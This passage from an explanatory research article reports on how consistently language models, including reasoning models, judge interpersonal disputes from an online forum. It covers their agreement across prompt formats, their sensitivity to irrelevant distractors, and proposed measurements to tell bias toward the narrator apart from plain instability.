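The researchers also gave the 1,200 posts to four reasoning models, using the three formats that ask for a verdict. Two of the models have a close counterpart without reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three formats 69.2% of the time with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek R1 did so 61.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for DeepSeek V3. OpenAI's o3-mini had a rate 19.5 percentage points higher than GPT-4.1's, but the two models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to reasoning.

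Reasoning may have reduced the bias more than it reduced the instability. Among the reasoning models' flips, 48 cleared the narrator and 38 blamed them, which is compatible with an even split. The count is small, though, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva don't make clear which comparisons it covers.

The written reasoning also suggests that some disputes are hard for any model. When one model's reasoning included a check on its own judgment, such as considering the other side's case, the other models' reasoning did too on the same dispute 85.2% of the time. Where such checks appeared in all three formats, the verdicts agreed only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% where they appeared in none. Checks seem to be more common when a case is close, so they are probably a sign of fragility and not its cause.

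### Measurements that would settle the causes

The extra blame after persuasive sentences and the drift between formats both go too consistently in one direction for fragility alone to explain them. It is less clear how far each change moves the scores, and whether the narrator's voice has a separate effect.

Measuring the probability of each verdict would help with the first question, because it would show whether GPT-4.1's extra flips under van Nuenen and Sachdeva's harmless edits came from small disturbances to close cases or from larger shifts. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) measured these probabilities in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, after putting short, emotional but irrelevant passages before 250 disputes from the same forum. They reported both the average size of the shifts and the average net shift. Unpleasant passages moved the probability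 of some verdicts by as much as 28 percentage points on average, but mostly not in the same direction across the four models. A single model could still shift consistently in one direction, so researchers need to check each model separately.

Researchers could address the second question by having both parties tell the same story. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses 1,591 such pairs and counts how often a model clears both narrators. It might do so because it favours whoever is speaking, or because it thinks no one was at fault and has only two verdicts to choose from. Offering all four verdicts on blame would distinguish these explanations. A model that thinks no one was at fault could say so in both tellings, while one that favours the speaker would blame the other party in both. A model that was unsure should blame the other party in both tellings about as often as it blames the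 speaker in both.
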